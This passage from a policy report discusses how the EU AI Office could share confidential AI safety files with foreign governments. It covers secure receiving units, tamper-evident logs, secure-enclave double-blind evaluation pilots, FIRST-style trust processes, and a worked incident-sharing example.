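The unit reads the files on computers with no connection to the internet or to the ministry's email and shared folders. This also keeps the files away from the AI assistants in ordinary office software, which could index a confidential report and repeat part of it to someone else. A separate machine receives the files, and an official carries them to the offline computers on an encrypted drive. The procedure is slow, and staff under pressure will be tempted to photograph a page or retype a paragraph into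 an email, so the unit needs an approved way to send short warnings quickly.

Who holds the encryption keys usually matters more than how strong the cipher is. The AI Office can encrypt each file with the unit's public key, so that only the matching private key will open it. The unit keeps the private key in a tamper-resistant device that takes two of its three members to unlock. The government's IT department can then store the encrypted files but not read them. If that department also has the key, anyone who breaks into the department can read every file.

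The system records who opens, prints or copies a file, and when. An ordinary log is weak evidence because an administrator who steals a file can delete the entry. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. An administrator could still recalculate all the later fingerprints to match, so the unit should send the latest one to the AI Office every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the files, but the AI Office can use it later to check whether anyone has rewritten the log.

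Every page a reader sees carries that reader's name and the time. The AI Office can also vary the spacing or wording slightly between copies, so that it can trace a leaked page to one copy. These marks mainly deter people, since a reader can avoid them by summarising the document in their own words. They can also mislead an investigator if a thief used an innocent official's password.

Each file is given a deletion date on the day it arrives. Deletion is easiest if each file has its own encryption key, because destroying all copies of the key makes every copy of the file unreadable, including backups. A second official watches the deletion. The unit then sends the AI Office a signed record of it with the matching log entries, although nobody can prove that a reader has not kept a photograph of the file.

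An auditor from outside the ministry, perhaps from the national audit office, should test the unit every year, not just read its policies. The auditor could have an official who is not on the list ask for a file, or pick ten log entries and ask the readers why they opened those documents. The auditor could also plant a dummy file in the unit and later search the ministry's ordinary network for it.

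If the unit suspects a leak, it should tell the AI Office within 24 hours, without waiting for confirmation. The first notice can be short, but it needs to identify the file, who may have it and whether the intruder still has access.

Most AI safety material probably does not need the protection governments give to military secrets. Pistillo and Stix believe the UK AI Security Institute most likely handles what developers send it as "official-sensitive-commercial". "Official" is the lowest of Britain's three classification grades, and "sensitive" and "commercial" are extra markings. They wrote that in 2024, about less capable models, and the institute has since tightened its security. On 1 October 2026 it published an update on changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remains. The AI Office should not reject a new unit just for having unfinished security work when one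 of the best-funded institutes in the world has some too.

### What a certificate and a colour label prove

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working system for managing information security. The organisation has identified its risks, chosen measures to control them and made people responsible for checking those measures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit each year, so it is good evidence that someone will notice problems and fix them.

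The certificate is weaker evidence that a particular room is secure, even if it covers that room. The standard lets an organisation leave out common controls if it can justify the omission, so two organisations with the same certificate may protect their files very differently. The organisation records its choices in a statement of applicability, which a ministry should send with the certificate. Auditors also check only samples, so they could easily miss that someone had copied a file.

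The Traffic Light Protocol is weaker proof, because it is only a set of labels for how widely a recipient may share information. RED information is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients can share AMBER information with colleagues and clients who need to know it, while AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN information can circulate within a professional community, and CLEAR information can go to anyone. Security teams in many countries use these labels, so an official in Nairobi is likely to read them the same way as one in Brussels.

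A label does not encrypt anything or show that the recipient is trustworthy. Under the protocol's definitions, the labels are also not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a court could order a ministry to release a document marked RED. A confidentiality arrangement can strengthen the labels by attaching a binding handling rule to each one.

The labels also do not show which governments may have a document. American agencies do this by marking documents "REL TO", followed by the countries or organisations that may receive them. Pistillo and Stix suggest a version for AI safety institutes. The AI Office could put a similar list on each file, which would help most when several countries share a unit.

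### Four ways to let a country see a file

| Method | Where the full file stays | What the recipient gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted summary | With the AI Office | A document to keep and act on | The editor may cut something the recipient needs |
| Supervised reading room | On EU premises | A chance to read and take approved notes | Travel makes it slow |
| Remote viewing | On the AI Office's server | Pages on a screen at home | A reader can photograph the screen |
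| Secure enclave | Encrypted in protected hardware | Only the results both sides approved | It answers only questions that someone wrote in advance |

A redacted summary places the fewest demands on the recipient and is the right starting point for most governments. But the editor in Brussels does not know local conditions. If a hospital tool fails mainly when notes mix English with another language, the editor might cut that as a technical detail, although it would be the most important line in the report for a ministry in Nairobi. The AI Office can reduce this problem by answering follow-up questions.

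In a supervised reading room, visitors leave their phones outside, read while AI Office staff watch, and have their notes checked before they go. This suits a file that a government needs to read once, such as a model report before a large public purchase. Flying two officials from Dhaka to Brussels costs much less than running a secure unit for a year. However, a reading room is little use in an emergency, and it can't stop officials from remembering what they read.

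Remote viewing is faster. The file stays on the AI Office's server, and the reader receives only an image of each page. The AI Office can keep its own access log and cut off a reader within seconds, without asking anybody to delete anything. A hidden camera or an infected laptop could still capture the screen, so the AI Office might lend the ministry a locked-down device to use in a room without phones.

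Remote viewing is probably the best default for the most sensitive parts of a file. The legal conditions still apply when officials only read a file on a screen, but the ministry has to prove much less, because the AI Office needs to trust only one room and a few people and can largely ignore the ministry's other computers.

### What the enclave pilots showed

An enclave is protected hardware that encrypts data in memory while working on it, so that even the computer's owner cannot read the data. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which remote users can check before they send anything. Enclaves are useful for AI testing because the tester often has secret questions and the developer has a secret model. Without an enclave, either the tester has to show the developer the questions or the developer has to hand over the model.

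*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small trial of an enclave in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, which is an old public model, and five rows from a biology dataset. Each side supplied a fake version of its material so a researcher could write the test without seeing the original. Both sides then approved the code, and the enclave ran it, sent back the results and shut down.

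The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and writing the test and agreeing to it took the rest. The trial left some security problems open, including that the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the trial missed its main goal, since neither side had put a real secret at risk.

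Two tests using real secrets followed in 2026, both on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. The prompts covered dangers including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context.

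*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Once the two sides agree to work together, one of them rents the enclave. Renting gives that side no special power except to switch the enclave off. Both sides check the attestation, then upload their material and code. The enclave runs nothing until each side has reviewed and approved the other's code. They also choose in advance who receives the results.

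The code review is the hardest part, because the developer's code can contain trade secrets. If the developer hides those parts, the tester cannot be sure that the hidden code does not copy the test questions and send them out. To solve this, the developer can black out sections while software checks that they use only operations from an approved list, which includes ordinary mathematics and excludes anything that can reach a network. The tester can hide code in the same way.

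*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the testers' prompts. The published accounts come from the organisations that took part, and the technical report gives no scores. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can agree to run such a test, but not evidence about the model's safety.

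The protection was also less complete than the design. Gemini depends on proprietary code that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI had to accept the test without being able to inspect or restrict all of that code. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly and compare fingerprints, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against them. Google ran the cloud and also owned the model, so it was the party the testers most needed to keep out. A ministry could reasonably ask for a different company's cloud, or at least for someone else to verify the attestation.

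Larger models run on many chips at once, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between those chips could reveal proprietary information.

The Singapore test is the most useful precedent for the Global South. Kenya could test a model with secret prompts in Kiswahili and reuse them the next year, when they would still be a fair test. The AI Office could not offer this alone, because the developer would have to agree and supply the model. Computing power should not be the main obstacle for a small model, since an enclave slows the work by less than 5 per cent. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck, so the ministry would need a lawyer and an engineer who could follow the code. Commercial services are also appearing, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites one from Microsoft as a sign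 that running language models in protected hardware is becoming practical.

An authority that used an enclave would still need the receiving unit. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves, so a tester who asks about weapons may still end up holding dangerous text. An enclave also doesn't help with an incident report, because officials have to read it.

### How computer emergency teams earn trust

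Computer emergency teams respond to cyberattacks and warn one another about new ones. Many belong to a global association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which admits members based on written evidence and recommendations from existing members.

FIRST (2023) requires a candidate to find two member teams to sponsor it, and the main sponsor must come from outside the candidate's parent organisation. The candidate scores itself using the Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3). The main sponsor reviews the scores and visits for about a day, in person or by video. Both sponsors then write letters of support, a committee reviews the application, and the other members can object before the board votes. The process takes about seven months.

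SIM3 rates about 45 aspects of a team's organisation, people, tools and processes on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 1, the staff know what to do but have not written it down. At level 2, they have written it down. At level 3, the head of the team has formally approved it, and at level 4, someone above the team checks that it happens. FIRST sets minimum levels for only 11 aspects. It requires level 3 for a team's mandate and authority but only level 2 for handling confidential information. FIRST strongly encourages the sponsor to check premises, access controls and network security, but does not require it.

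A team's FIRST membership therefore shows that other teams know it and are willing to vouch for it, and that it has a written procedure for confidential information, but not that anyone has checked its security. Under an older FIRST site-visit guide, hosted on a website of the West African bloc ECOWAS, the association's leaders could admit a team whatever the visit had found.

Ghana's national team, CERT-GH, joined FIRST in May 2021. MyJoyOnline's *Ghana joins two international organisations to promote domestic cyber security development* says experts affiliated with FIRST had carried out "a rigorous assessment" beforehand. FIRST began using SIM3 to check candidates that November, so Ghana passed under the earlier rules. Its membership is good evidence that a West African public body can win the confidence of foreign specialists. It is weaker evidence of how CERT-GH handles confidential information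 today, and it would not cover a Ghanaian AI ministry.

AI authorities could adapt SIM3 fairly easily, because the Open CSIRT Foundation (2021), which maintains it, lets each organisation that uses it set its own minimum levels. CSIRTAmericas' *CSIRTs Americas Baseline* (2025) sets them for teams in the Organization of American States. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also bases its framework for national teams on SIM3 (*CSIRTs Maturity*), so some European officials would already understand the scores. A version for AI safety files could require level 4 for handling confidential information and make the security policy and regular audits compulsory, which FIRST does not.

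Sponsorship may be the more valuable idea. A European regulator that had worked with a ministry for a year could tell the AI Office things that no certificate records, such as whether the ministry's officials admit mistakes. The regulator's own reputation would suffer if it vouched for a careless partner. But sponsorship favours countries that already have contacts. FIRST's staff can help with introductions, and the AI Office would have to do the same for ministries that no European regulator knows.

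The fees are modest. An undated and probably old flyer from FIRST lists an annual fee of $2,000 and an $800 application fee, waived for teams that take part in the International Telecommunication Union's exercises.

### One unit for several countries

Most of a receiving unit's costs are fixed. A secure room, a security officer and a yearly audit cost about the same for three readers as for ten, so five small countries could each save a great deal by sharing one unit. They could also afford better specialists together than any could alone, and the AI Office would need to negotiate only one arrangement and inspect only one place.

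Regional cybersecurity bodies in Africa could help to start a common office. The African Network of Cybersecurity Authorities had 21 members in September 2025, and six more countries wanted to join, according to TechAfrica News' *ANCA Grows as Six Nations Signal Intent to Join* (2025). The Africa Center for Strategic Studies (2024) reported that ECOWAS and its southern counterpart, SADC, were both trying to set up or deepen regional cooperation on cybersecurity. But these are forums for cooperation, and keeping another government's secrets in a common office is a much bigger commitment.

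FIRST has at least accepted a team shared between two organisations. TENET's *South African NREN CSIRT attains FIRST membership* describes a "virtual team" that the two staff together to protect South Africa's research network. However, both organisations are in the same country, so the same law covers them.

Sharing a unit across borders would create new risks. One break-in would expose everything that all five countries had received, which would make the unit a more attractive target. If one country's official leaked a file, the AI Office might suspend all five. The host country's courts could demand documents, and another member's parliament might summon the staff its country had sent. Article 78(5) refers to the regulatory authorities of third countries, and a regional organisation may not count as one. The national regulators could avoid this legal doubt by signing together and choosing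 one of themselves as host.

Each government would still need competent people at home. UNIDIR's *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025) argues that a national emergency team's ability to work with foreign teams depends heavily on how its government has set it up. Something similar is probably true of AI. A regional unit in Accra might understand a warning within an hour, but only a national authority could suspend the hospital tool. A sensible compromise would be for the shared unit to hold the few dangerous files and for each country to receive ordinary warnings directly.

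### One incident report in three versions

Suppose an AI customer-service agent reveals other people's account details when someone types a certain input. Thieves exploit this flaw at a European bank, and the developer sends the AI Office an incident report. Twenty-five Kenyan banks use the same product. Kenya and the EU both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), the new name for the network of AI safety institutes, so their officials may know each other. Suppose Kenya has also signed a confidentiality arrangement, since membership does not provide one. The recipient is the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which has a clear interest because account details are personal data.

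The AI Office removes the European customers' details and writes three versions:

| Audience | What they learn | Label | How they get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public and all banks | Which product is faulty, what it does and which function to switch off | CLEAR | Public notice |
| Two security staff at each of the 25 banks | The same, plus signs of an attack to look for in their records and a temporary fix | AMBER+STRICT | Encrypted message |
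| Ten named specialists at the commissioner's office and the central bank | The full report, including the input and the root cause | RED | Remote viewing |

The 50 bank staff hear first and have a day to switch off the function, because thieves could also learn from a public notice where to look. The specialists can read the input but cannot copy it from the screen, so they cannot easily test the banks' agents themselves. They could ask the developer to run the input against each bank's agent while they watch, and to report which agents failed.

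Kenya's weak exemption for foreign information affects each version differently. The public notice contains nothing to protect. The full report stays on a server in Brussels, so the commissioner could argue that the office does not hold it, although any notes taken in Nairobi might have to be released. The middle version is the most exposed, because copies are in Kenyan files and the exemption may not cover them. The AI Office should write that version assuming it could become public within weeks, by which time the banks should have fixed the fault.

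Sending all 60 people the full report would be simpler but would increase the risk of a leak. If each reader has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of readers. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 5 per cent with 10 readers and 26 per cent with 60. If the readers kept their access for five years, the chance would rise to about 22 per cent for 10 readers and 78 per cent for 60, so ending access early can reduce the risk nearly as much as limiting the number of readers.

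The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is certainly wrong. People in the same office share habits and a manager, and one bank employee in debt may be a bigger danger than the other 59 readers together. More importantly, a thief who breaks into the server gets the file however few people are allowed to read it. If the yearly chance of such a break-in is 2 per cent, the total risk is about 7 per cent with 10 readers and 27 per cent with 60. Cutting the list to three would lower it to about 3.5 per cent, but more than half of that would come from the break-in, which only better security can prevent.
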